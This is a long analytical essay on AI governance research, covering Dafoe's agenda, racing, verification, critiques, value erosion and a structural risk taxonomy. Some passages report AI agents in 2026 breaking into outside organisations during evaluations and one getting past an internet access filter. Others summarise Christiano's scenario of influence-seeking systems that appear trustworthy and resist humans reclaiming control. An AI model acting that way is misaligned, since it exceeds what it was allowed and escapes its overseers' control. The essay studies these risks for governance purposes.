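The example assumes that developers do all the safety work at the end. In his earlier slides, Dafoe listed two separate questions: how much safety work costs, and whether developers could do it alongside their other work. If they could, the 50 percent case might increase costs without causing any delay. He also asked whether a developer could demonstrate that its system was safe, and whether everyone would agree on what "safe" meant. Inspectors could not enforce even a cheap precaution without both.

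Even people who agree on a medium cost can disagree about governance. Dafoe described four views they might hold. The first is that companies may already have enough reason to be careful, since nobody wants to build a bridge that falls down. The second is that they may acquire it after a few accidents, through lawsuits, regulation and pressure from customers. Dafoe noted in a footnote that this assumes accidents people can recover from will happen before any that they can't. The third is that the incentives may never be quite right, but people will muddle through, as they have with nuclear weapons. The fourth and most pessimistic is that profit, overconfidence and the pursuit of power will prevent developers from taking the time they need. Dafoe illustrated it with the conjecture about testing time that he had put to his Boston audience.

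These percentages represent opinions that Dafoe did not base on measurements, and he did not say which view he held. They were still useful because they turned a vague argument about whether AI is dangerous into one about costs and incentives. When a reader posted the agenda on LessWrong and asked others to quote its most important parts, a commenter chose this passage as a good way of making the difficulty of alignment concrete.

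### Securitisation, races and verification

In 2018, researchers did most basic AI research in the open, because they win recognition by publishing. Dafoe asked what might lead governments to securitise this research, meaning to treat it as a matter of national security and close it off. He also asked which legal powers they could use, and how companies and researchers would respond. He saw a case for secrecy, because if close races are more dangerous, a leader should arguably try to stop its capabilities from spreading. But he also thought that governments might take over AI development merely because they believed it had great military potential, and that this could start a heavily funded race. Secrecy could therefore also help convince rivals that they were in a race.

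Public opinion could have a similar effect. American intelligence agencies knew about the Soviet Union's progress on the satellite Sputnik before its launch in 1957, and President Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade the public that the launch was not very significant. The public was not persuaded, and within months the United States had reorganised its technology policy and created the research agency now known as DARPA. Dafoe wanted to know what kind of event could provoke a similar reaction to AI.

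Dafoe defined a technology race by the large gains from being ahead of others. He treated the race model's prediction that small leads are dangerous as a hypothesis. He cited a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is fiercest when the competitors are far apart. He later helped test the idea in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. He also asked whether the leader would know how far ahead it was, and whether it could keep its lead by closing off its research.

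He suggested that states were more likely to cooperate on AI if they:

- saw great danger in not cooperating
- already trusted one another
- agreed on what compliance meant
- could verify it quickly and publicly
- would lose little if another state cheated
- had little to gain from cheating themselves

AI looked unpromising on the last four. Dafoe was more hopeful about the first, since states might come to see unrestricted racing as a threat to their existence. He was also hopeful about trust, because China and the West had a more cooperative relationship than the rivals in earlier arms races. That judgement looks worse since October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, largely for military reasons.

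Dafoe then described four kinds of international institution, each stronger than the one before. The first would only write safety standards, to make clear what counted as compliance, and he thought this was almost certainly feasible and worth doing. The second would also check compliance and authorise states to impose sanctions. The third would enforce the rules itself. The fourth, a world authority, would control the technology and have a monopoly on developing its dangerous forms.

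The last idea came from a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an Atomic Development Authority. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that the world had almost achieved strong global control of a powerful technology then, and he largely blamed Stalin for the failure. But he explained why AI would be harder to control. The American planners could identify steps in producing nuclear material that a country had little reason to take unless it wanted a bomb, and inspectors could concentrate on those. AI has no such obvious steps, because a system built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one. Countries also have much more to gain economically from AI than they had from nuclear energy.

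Verification would therefore need new methods. Dafoe asked whether engineers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities, so that an inspector could check what the machine was meant to do without learning how it worked. He also pointed to cryptography research that might let a computer search encrypted data for signs of a crime without revealing the rest. If something similar worked for AI, a company or a state could prove it was keeping an agreement without giving away its secrets.

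### Calo's roadmap

Other researchers had mapped the subject very differently. The law professor Ryan Calo set out five areas in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Calo, 2017): justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy and power, and taxation and the displacement of labour. Most were already current issues. For instance, people were objecting to secret algorithms that helped courts sentence defendants, and regulators needed to decide how safe a product had to be and who should certify it.

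Several topics appear in both documents, but the questions about them differ. Calo discussed the threat to privacy from software that recognises patterns in personal data. Dafoe asked whether the same software could make a dictatorship permanent.

Calo also wanted enforceable rules. He preferred the word "policy" to "ethics" partly because nobody can enforce ethics, and he expected the few companies that dominated AI to favour ethical standards that they could drop without penalty. Dafoe was interested in enforcement too and would have had little reason to object. But Dafoe wrote mainly about global institutions, some of which would have to be invented, while Calo gave more attention to how existing governments could hire experts, buy AI and hold its makers to account.

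They disagreed most over extreme risk. Calo called the fear that AI threatens humanity's existence "oddly tenacious". The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk machines will not win* (2017) quoted him arguing that nothing in the literature suggested AI could match the full intelligence of even a lower mammal, and that almost all the warnings came from people without formal training in the field, such as Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bostrom.

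Calo's point about training was already weak in 2017. Amodei and other machine-learning researchers had published on AI accidents the year before, and the median respondent in the 2016 survey had given a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. His point about ability was stronger, since most systems did one narrow task. But it described what AI could do then, and Dafoe was writing about the decades to come. It has weakened since, because AI systems can now write good essays and solve olympiad mathematics problems.

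Calo conceded that an existential threat, if real, would seem to outweigh every other concern, so the disagreement was mostly about probability. When Wiblin asked how he would answer sceptics, Dafoe replied that society should spread its efforts over many risks, and that anyone who can't confidently rule out a risk that large should support some research on it. This is a good argument for funding a small field, but it does not show how large the field should become.

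### Which questions became research programmes

By June 2019 some of the agenda's questions had turned into projects. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019), a set of slides, added "policy" as a fourth heading, for turning long-term goals into practical steps. It also listed two projects that followed from Dafoe's questions about state control. Four researchers, including Jade Leung and Dafoe, were studying the influence that the US government and AI companies had over each other. Dafoe and Waqar Zaidi were studying earlier proposals for international control of powerful technology. Their lessons included that scientists can be politically powerful and that cooperation depends on trust.

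Computing power, or compute, grew from one item in Dafoe's list of inputs into a research programme of its own. In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and others explained its appeal in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Chips are also physical objects, so a government can count them or refuse to export them, which is much harder to do with an algorithm. Lawmakers also used compute to set a threshold in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

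Work on standards began within a year of the agenda. Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance*, published by FHI in 2019, argued that AI researchers should help write international standards through existing bodies. This proposal resembled the weakest of Dafoe's four institutions, which he had also thought the most feasible.

Verification developed more slowly. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage and many co-authors proposed ways for developers to prove claims about their systems, including outside audits and secure hardware. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might check whether a country was secretly training a forbidden model. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the numbers the model had learned so far, and the developer would have to show that these came from a permitted training run. The scheme depended on technical methods that still had to be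 developed, so it showed only that verification might be possible, not that states could rely on it.

Ideal governance, which Dafoe described in 2018 as the least developed part of both his agenda and the field, remained underdeveloped. His 2019 slides listed at least three projects on the technical landscape and several on politics, but only one on ideal governance, the paper on policy goals that he, Bostrom and Flynn had drafted in 2016, before the agenda existed. The organisers of the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals later used Dafoe's original pages to cover the subject, and released them as an audio recording, *International Security and AI Ideal Governance sections of AI Governance*.

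Dafoe had suggested that it might be easier to agree on sharing future wealth before anyone knew who would own it. The Windfall Clause, which he listed under policy in 2019, was a specific proposal based on this idea. Companies would promise in advance to distribute profits above some threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year, to all of humanity.

Dafoe's advice on choosing a topic helps explain the difference. He thought a question was easier to work on if a researcher could approach it with a clear method, study it separately from other questions, or reduce it to matters of fact. Researchers studying compute can count chips, and governments want the results, but those designing a just order for a world with superintelligence have nothing comparable to measure and no obvious client. Dafoe had hoped to recruit political scientists and constitutional scholars, who already knew a great deal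 about designing governments, but in 2018 he found that hardly anyone had applied this knowledge to AI.

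## What the governance researchers said alignment work left out

In his agenda, Dafoe named dangers that would remain even if machines always did what their owners wanted, but he wrote less about why people who worried about advanced AI had concentrated on alignment. He took up that question in a 2020 essay, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, which describes three ways of picturing advanced AI, each of which draws attention to different risks.

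In the superintelligence perspective, one or a few machine agents become vastly more capable than people, so the priority is to help the groups most likely to build such a machine do it safely. The ecology perspective instead envisions a worldwide mixture of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or companies. One of Dafoe's examples was Eric Drexler's forecast that developers will build many superhuman but narrow AI services, which would be easier to make safe than a single general agent. The general-purpose-technology perspective compares AI to steam power or electricity. On this view, even fairly ordinary AI could make repression cheaper, reduce workers' share of income or undermine nuclear deterrence.

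More than one of these perspectives can be right. Dafoe argued that superintelligence was sufficient for an existential catastrophe but not necessary. AI could also make such a catastrophe more likely indirectly, for instance by leaving democracies less able to deliberate about it. He compared this to cancer, where policies that reduce smoking can do more good than spending on chemotherapy.

Four separate arguments about the limits of alignment run through what Dafoe and his colleagues wrote and said in these years.

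### Competition can keep safety methods out of use

The best-known argument concerns races:

1. Making a powerful AI system safe takes time or reduces its performance.
2. A developer gains a great deal from being ahead of its rivals, while other people would bear most of the harm from a disaster.
3. A developer that accepts a delay when its rivals do not may lose its place.
4. Therefore developers may leave a safety method unused even when they know that it works.

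Dafoe gave a version of this argument to his Boston audience in 2017, and the race model of Armstrong and colleagues expresses it mathematically.

One reader of the 2020 essay objected that competition often makes products safer, since parents pay more for safe baby products and carmakers advertise their safety records. Dafoe replied that by safety he meant the precautions that remain after a developer has taken all those that help it win. He described competitive pressure as the slope dp/dx, where p(x) is a developer's chance of winning when it invests x in winning and its rivals' investment stays fixed. The slope is flat in a lottery, and for a developer so far ahead that extra effort changes nothing. It can be steep when rivals are level, and then time spent on anything else may lose the developer the race.

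This answer makes safety conflict with winning by definition, so the open question is how much safety work companies have no competitive reason to do. Some safety work does help them compete. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Alignment researchers had helped develop the method, and companies needed no regulator to make them adopt it because it made the product better. But customers do not always want safety. When Ford offered seat belts for $27 in the 1950s, only 2 percent of buyers took them.

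The same reader thought the real problem was harm to outsiders, and that competition would not lead to too much risk if advanced AI endangered only its developers and their customers. Dafoe answered that people in a close contest may rationally accept more danger to themselves in order to keep up. Making developers pay for the harm they do to others would correct the problem the reader described, but it might do little about rivals willing to risk their own survival.

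### Pauses and pledges in 2026

The conduct of AI companies in 2026 is a partial test of the argument about races. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the race model predicts, in which a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead.

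Yet several companies paused or delayed their work later that year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

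In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Press Trust of India reported that the trigger was an agent that got past an internet access filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task in internal tests.

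These decisions count against the strongest version of the argument, that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI stopped even though Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. But the pauses followed embarrassing incidents, some of which affected outsiders, so the companies had legal and commercial reasons to stop as well as concern for safety. The pauses that had ended by early October lasted only weeks. They provide little evidence about whether a company would accept a delay of a year or more because of a danger only its own staff could see.

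Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was voluntary, and no court could enforce it.

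By early October, the companies had agreed to inspections, which need not slow them down much, but had not committed to slowing down together. The argument about races predicts this pattern. A company can take precautions on its own if they barely slow it down, but it needs some assurance about its rivals before it accepts precautions that would slow it down a lot.

### An aligned system still serves someone

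Dafoe's colleagues also asked who would control a system that did exactly as it was told:

1. An aligned system pursues the goals of the people who control it.
2. Those goals may conflict with the interests of everyone else.
3. The more the system can do, the less its controllers need other people's cooperation.
4. Therefore alignment could increase a small group's power over everyone else, and society must still decide who controls the system and within what limits.

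In 2020 Dafoe used the term "constitution design" for the problem of how the developer of a superintelligence should set up control over it and share its benefits. He had earlier told Wiblin and Harris that autonomous weapons would free a ruler from depending on willing soldiers. A later essay, *Alignment is not all you need*, argues that if AI produces all wealth, ordinary people will also have no economic leverage to ensure that anyone treats them well. At present even a selfish government has some reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, because it depends on what they produce.

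Capable and obedient staff can serve a company's harmful purpose. In his research agenda, Dafoe compared aligning AI to the old problem of getting profit-seeking companies to create social value. One of his examples was Volkswagen, which deceived regulators about its cars' emissions. The cars' software detected when an official test was under way and reduced pollution until the test ended. The software worked as the people who commissioned it intended, and it exposed the public to pollution that the tests did not show.

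Alignment researchers can reply that they need not aim for mere obedience, because a machine that cared about humanity as a whole would refuse to help a tyrant. This protection depends on somebody choosing to build that machine, and a would-be tyrant will prefer an obedient one.

A better reply is that aligned AI would help people solve the remaining problems. Paul Christiano suggested this in 2019 after a commenter listed dangers such as AI-powered propaganda that drives everyone effectively insane. Christiano classed several of these dangers as separate from alignment, but thought that solving alignment might let people build systems that help with them. An honest and capable adviser could help a government draft a treaty or detect a plot. The reply is weaker if the people who control the best systems are the problem, because they can ignore the advice.

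Spreading control more widely has its own dangers. The LessWrong discussion *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concerns a world in which many people own powerful aligned systems. One participant thought that the biggest gap in many plans for AI was what to do after building an aligned system strong enough to take over, or how to stop anyone from building an unaligned one. Unless defence turns out to be much easier than attack, spreading such systems from one group to thousands would leave everyone dependent on the goodwill of the worst group instead of a single group.

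*Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, describes the view that AI will mainly speed up ordinary progress, and that many of the resulting risks are hard to predict and easier to deal with as they arise. Waiting is reasonable for risks that develop slowly and leave their victims able to respond, but it is a poor approach to a seizure of power, since the people who would need to respond may no longer be able to.

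### War and tyranny without a malfunction

Some of the founders' worries needed neither superintelligence nor a technical fault:

1. Governments can use AI to follow their opponents, replace soldiers and find an enemy's hidden missiles.
2. A system that does these things well is working as intended.
3. These uses weaken some of the checks that now make dictatorship and nuclear war less likely.
4. Therefore AI can contribute to a catastrophe even if every system is aligned.

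In a 2020 essay, Dafoe added a more general route to war, through what political scientists call a commitment problem. If AI is about to make one country much stronger than its neighbour, both would be better off with a peaceful bargain, and the rising country may promise not to use its future strength to demand more. But nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is stronger, so its neighbour may decide to fight now, while it still has a chance. This can happen even if both governments are rational and well informed and no machine fails.

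Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in Dafoe's group, examined this case critically in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at a 2018 conference in London. He called many of the concerns about instability plausible and important, but said that hardly anyone had researched them, so it was unclear whether AI would be destabilising. He added that people who care mainly about the very long run should ask whether a war would have lasting effects, since a mid-sized one might not.

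Garfinkel went further in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He argued that someone who wants to prevent a great-power war could work on many things besides AI, such as hypersonic missiles, US–China relations, or who wins elections. Changes in military technology have arguably not been the main reason the risk of war has varied. A technology can also be enormously important without giving anyone much influence over its effects. An English person in 1780 who foresaw the whole industrial revolution would still have struggled to make the present day foreseeably better.

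Garfinkel also doubted that political outcomes last. The American constitution has shaped politics for more than two centuries and Confucianism has lasted far longer, but ancient Egypt was a great power for thousands of years and now has little influence. This is fair evidence against expecting any particular arrangement to be permanent. It is weaker evidence that dictatorships using AI would end, because every past government depended on people who could desert, rebel or grow old. For the same reason, there is no direct historical evidence that such a dictatorship would last.

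Garfinkel agreed with the conclusion that AI could contribute to war. But his doubts weaken a further inference that readers can easily make without noticing, that working on AI is therefore the best way to prevent war.

He was at least as critical of the classic arguments about alignment. Many involved a system that became extremely capable in a sudden jump and then received a simple goal, whereas machine-learning researchers generally shape a system's behaviour while its abilities grow. Another emphasis was how hard it is to state human preferences precisely, but researchers had already trained systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, which nobody can specify precisely either. He also questioned arguments of the form "most possible minds would seek power". He pointed out that most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane include at least one open window, but engineers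 do not choose a combination at random.

Garfinkel expected that if progress was gradual, people would see smaller failures before any catastrophic one. The break-ins of summer 2026 fit that expectation. They also show the limits of his comparison with faces and helicopters, because a system can understand instructions very well and still go beyond them.

In the 2018 talk Garfinkel warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing. Its members may then be defending a conclusion they reached long ago. The founders turned to politics while the older arguments about superintelligence were coming under attack, so a sceptic could suspect them of this. The suspicion mostly doesn't fit Dafoe, who had studied war before he studied AI and was warning about races and nuclear stability by 2018. Garfinkel still thought AI safety and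 governance were among the most promising subjects to work on, partly because fewer than a hundred people in the world were probably working on their very long-term effects.

### Values can disappear without a single failure

The remaining argument concerns what Dafoe called value erosion:

1. People care about some things that do not help them compete.
2. Under intense competition, those who give these things up gain wealth and power over those who keep them.
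3. The others must follow or lose influence.
4. Therefore much of what people value could disappear although every system works and nobody wants the result.

Dafoe's 2020 essay extended the argument about races from safety to any value that conflicts with winning. He suggested that global competition might already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. The reader who had defended baby products disputed these examples, arguing that consumers often willingly trade their privacy for cheaper services, and that governments that spy on their citizens are not under strong competitive pressure to do so. Each value needs its own evidence, because people sometimes give things up when they prefer something else.

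A law can protect a value from competition by binding every competitor at once. Nineteenth-century factory owners who employed children could undercut those who did not, until Parliament restricted child labour for all of them. No authority can reliably bind competing states in this way, so the argument is most worrying at the international level.

Dafoe linked value erosion to Christiano's writing about "greedy" patterns that spread at the expense of everything else. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) gave a two-part account of failure and rejected the usual picture of a malicious machine that suddenly overpowers humanity.

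The first part starts from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. A police force, for example, can reduce reported crime without reducing crime, and a company can raise its profits by manipulating its customers instead of helping them. Machine learning is much better suited to pursuing measurable goals, because it works by trying many strategies and keeping those that score well. For a while people notice when a measure has gone wrong and replace it, but as the economy becomes too complicated for them to follow, they have to delegate this job to systems that also pursue something measurable. A country that tries to stop the process falls behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for some time, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

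The second part of *What failure looks like* concerns systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and such systems would perform well because doing so gains them influence. Testers who favour systems that seem trustworthy also reward those that are good at seeming so. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he found it very plausible that it would by default. The systems would behave well until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack caused many automated systems to fail together, and people could not then recover control. This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it involves many systems across an economy and does not require one project to be far ahead.

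In 2021, on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described how gradual delegation could become irreversible. Once people had handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done, and the workers could stop them from taking it back.

Christiano said explicitly that his story describes what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want. It resembles value erosion, but it is not evidence that aligned systems would cause it. For governance researchers, the story described a technical failure that would look from the outside like lobbying, misleading statistics and bad management, so a government that waited for an obvious accident before acting might never see one.

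### Whether institutions are the new bottleneck

All four arguments imply that institutions matter, but Dafoe went further in the agenda, calling the right institutions plausibly "close to a necessary and sufficient condition". Later in the agenda, he used almost the same words about a high degree of caution before anyone deploys powerful systems. The two statements are consistent if institutions matter mainly because they make developers cautious.

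Taken literally, the claim about institutions is too strong. Calling them necessary conflicts with Dafoe's own concession that a "technical miracle" might work without them. Whether they are sufficient depends on what "right" means. If the right institutions are whichever ones would succeed, the claim is true by definition. If they are laws, inspections and treaties that people know how to create, the claim fails where nobody knows how to make the technology safe, just as caution doesn't help a moon-landing crew if nobody can find the fault before take-off. Dafoe took the moon-landing comparison from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

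It makes more sense to treat technical methods and institutions as separate conditions:

| | Developers know how to align powerful AI | Developers do not know how |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions restrain developers and owners | Most of the danger is manageable | People are safe only while everyone refrains from building it |
| Institutions do not restrain them | Racing, tyranny, war and value erosion remain | All of these remain, and so does loss of control |

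Dafoe wrote in a 2020 essay that progress on either technical safety or governance can sometimes make up for a lack of progress on the other, since less competition leaves more time for safety work. Sometimes progress on one also makes the other more useful, as when a technical method for verifying what a system does makes a treaty possible.

Yudkowsky has been the best-known defender of the view that the world most lacks technical knowledge. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contained the simple ideas that really work. He thought people could probably use it to build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without it, he expected the first serious attempt to kill everyone, whatever voting rules or codes of conduct were in place. But he had also concluded that the technical solution would not arrive in time, so he demanded stronger institutions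 than Dafoe had. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres.

Other writers complained that hardly anyone was doing the technical work. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that the world had about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working to make machine learning more capable. If that was roughly right, governance researchers were assuming that a very small field would succeed.

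Some researchers have since become more optimistic about the technical problem. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had lowered his estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If they are right, the left-hand column of the table is the relevant one, and the founders' questions become more urgent. But these are two people's judgements, and Transformer argued that some of the biggest problems were far from solved.

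Uncertainty about the technical problem makes it harder to choose institutions. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns that planning only for the worst cases, such as a breakthrough that lets anyone build a dangerous superintelligence on an old phone, may lead to highly coercive and centralised world government. Dafoe had seen the same danger in 2018. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd looks instead for measures that help, or at least do little harm, on many views of the problem. He doesn't expect any single solution to guarantee safety, but thinks many partial ones could greatly improve the odds.

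In 2020 Dafoe himself predicted that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years ahead was almost certain to fail. His example was the attempt to control nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had foreseen atomic bombs in 1913, and his warning helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the need for global control. But the outcome depended on details that nobody could have foreseen, such as the negotiators' characters and Americans' mistaken belief that their monopoly would last a long time.

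He therefore estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the value of governance research came from something other than its written results. Research also trains experts and earns them the trust of people in power, so that they are ready when a decision has to be made. As Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest for alignment researchers, summarised the essay, research produces "assets" that help humanity make better decisions. This is a plausible account of how expertise works, but it makes the field hard to evaluate, because a group that has published little of use can always claim to be preparing for a future crisis.

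### The dispute over present harms

Other researchers thought that both safety and governance specialists were focusing on the wrong risks. In *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. That year the news organisation ProPublica had studied software that helped American judges predict whether defendants would reoffend. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had wrongly labelled Black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people. Crawford wrote in the *New York Times* that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom a machine predator might well be the biggest threat, while people who already faced discrimination were in danger now. In 2017 she and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now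 Institute at New York University to study the social effects of AI.

The criticism applied to GovAI as much as to alignment researchers. In his agenda, Dafoe asks what happens if AI concentrates power in the future, but someone an algorithm has wrongly marked as dangerous is already under someone else's power. The dispute was also about who gets attention and money. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on imaginary dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

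In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi used survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether concern about AI's future risks crowds out concern about its present harms. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and they remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it does not settle whether funders and legislators, who have limited budgets and time, neglect one subject when they take up the other.

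Dafoe's main answer to such criticism was that near-term and long-term issues overlap. He told his audience in 2017 that long-term issues often look like present ones "magnified a hundred-fold". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers in Cambridge, developed the point in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), where they argued that dividing the field into two camps was a mistake because the two sets of issues were connected.

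In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl at Oxford and Jess Whittlestone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" misled people by mixing up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will be felt, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A single case can be near-term on one question and long-term on another. For example, a government that uses face recognition to persecute a minority does extreme harm now with existing technology, and the effects could last for generations.

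Separating these questions removes some false disagreements, but it gives a funder no way to decide how to divide a budget between fixing a biased sentencing tool and reducing a small chance of extinction. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in *Bridging the gap* (2021) that the camps cooperate on policies they both supported without first agreeing on the reasons. Whistleblower protection was already one such policy. AI Now's 2018 report called for companies to protect employees who expose unethical work, and Dafoe's agenda, published a few months earlier, had listed protection for whistleblowers among the arrangements that AI safety might require.

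## Accidents, misuse and structure: the 2019 taxonomy

Racing, war and value erosion can do great harm even if nobody intends it and no machine malfunctions. The usual way of sorting AI risks in the late 2010s had no category for such cases. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published on 11 February 2019 by Lawfare, a website about national security law and policy, proposed adding one. It was written by Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot, a doctoral student in political science at Yale and an affiliate of GovAI. Governments had by then adopted nearly 20 national plans for AI, and many policy initiatives promised to reduce its risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared that these initiatives would address too few problems and consider too few solutions.

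### The last step in a causal chain

Most analysts divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Accidents are the unintended behaviour that Amodei and colleagues had studied. Misuse means a person uses AI unethically, and the clearest cases involve malicious intent.

Each category had its own remedies. People who worried about misuse discussed limits on publication and access, as Brundage and colleagues had a year earlier. People who worried about accidents tried to make systems more interpretable, so that humans could understand their behaviour, and more robust, so that errors or new situations would not cause catastrophic failures.

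Zwetsloot and Dafoe found this work useful but thought it concentrated on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Suppose a criminal clones a woman's voice and uses it to empty her bank account. The bank may have accepted voices as proof of identity because that was cheaper than checking documents, and the company that sold the cloning software may have skipped safeguards because its rivals had none. Arresting the criminal would change neither decision, so someone else could commit the same crime.

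### Agency and structure

Social scientists use "agency" for people's capacity to choose and act, and "structure" for the circumstances that shape their choices, such as laws, prices, rivals and the distribution of power. In a bank run, each depositor withdraws money because others are doing so and anyone who waits may get nothing. A depositor who stayed calm would lose her savings, and the bank would still fail. Deposit insurance works better than appeals for calm because it removes everyone's reason to rush. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz explained international rivalry in a similar way, arguing that without a world government to protect them, states have reason to arm themselves whatever their rulers are like.

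Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished the perspectives by asking what would happen if one agent changed. People concerned with misuse imagine changing a malicious person's motives, incentives or access to technology, while those concerned with accidents imagine a more patient, competent or careful engineer. Both groups expect the change to reduce the danger considerably. People taking the structural perspective assume that in many situations such a change would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

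Changing one agent can fail for two reasons. One is replacement. If an engineer refuses to release an unsafe product, her employer may give the job to somebody who will. The other is numbers. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If one laboratory became perfectly safe, the chance would fall only to 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61 percent. A rule that halved the risk at all ten would reduce the chance to about 40 percent.

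The same arithmetic makes the test hard to apply when many people cause a harm. If thousands of criminals use AI for fraud, arresting one of them hardly changes the total, yet fraud is plainly misuse. The arrest may still prevent one particular fraud, so the answer depends on whether the question is about that fraud or fraud overall. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also gave no figure for how much the risk must fall before one agent's behavior is a good enough explanation.

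### How AI can change the structure

AI can put pressure on decision-makers to take costly or dangerous risks, even if they are competent and mean well. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested asking whether a technology:

- makes it harder to tell defensive actions from aggressive ones
- gives many people abilities that can do harm as well as good
- creates uncertainty or misunderstanding
- sets private gain against public harm, or safety against performance
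- makes a competition look as if the winner will take everything

Their main example was nuclear deterrence, which Dafoe had discussed in his agenda. A simple calculation shows how AI could weaken it. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 if its enemy strikes first, and puts the probability of that at p. Its expected loss from waiting is then 100p. If the enemy's missiles are well hidden, the government also loses about 100 by striking first, because the enemy can retaliate with everything it has. Waiting is better unless an attack is certain. If AI helps the government find and destroy half of those missiles, it might lose only 50 by striking first, which is then the better choice if p exceeds 50 percent. The enemy can do the same calculation, which gives it a reason to strike early and so raises p.

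In this example, neither government wants a war and the fighting need not involve autonomous weapons, but AI would still have made war more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe admitted that nobody yet knew how plausible this scenario was.

They expected similar trouble in cyberspace. States break into one another's networks partly to learn what attacks to expect, but the victim can't easily tell whether an intruder is gathering information or preparing to do damage. Scholars call this the cybersecurity dilemma. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, each state has more reason to break into its rivals' networks early and to escalate quickly in a crisis.

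Their economic examples operated through prices and profits. AI may make it cheaper to replace workers with machines, make personal data easier to collect and sell, and favour big companies if its returns increase with scale. The agency test applies most clearly to monopoly. If the head of the leading company decided not to dominate the market, the economies of scale would remain and a rival could use them. The test is less clear for privacy, because one very large company or government could make a considerable difference by collecting less data.

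### The railways of 1914

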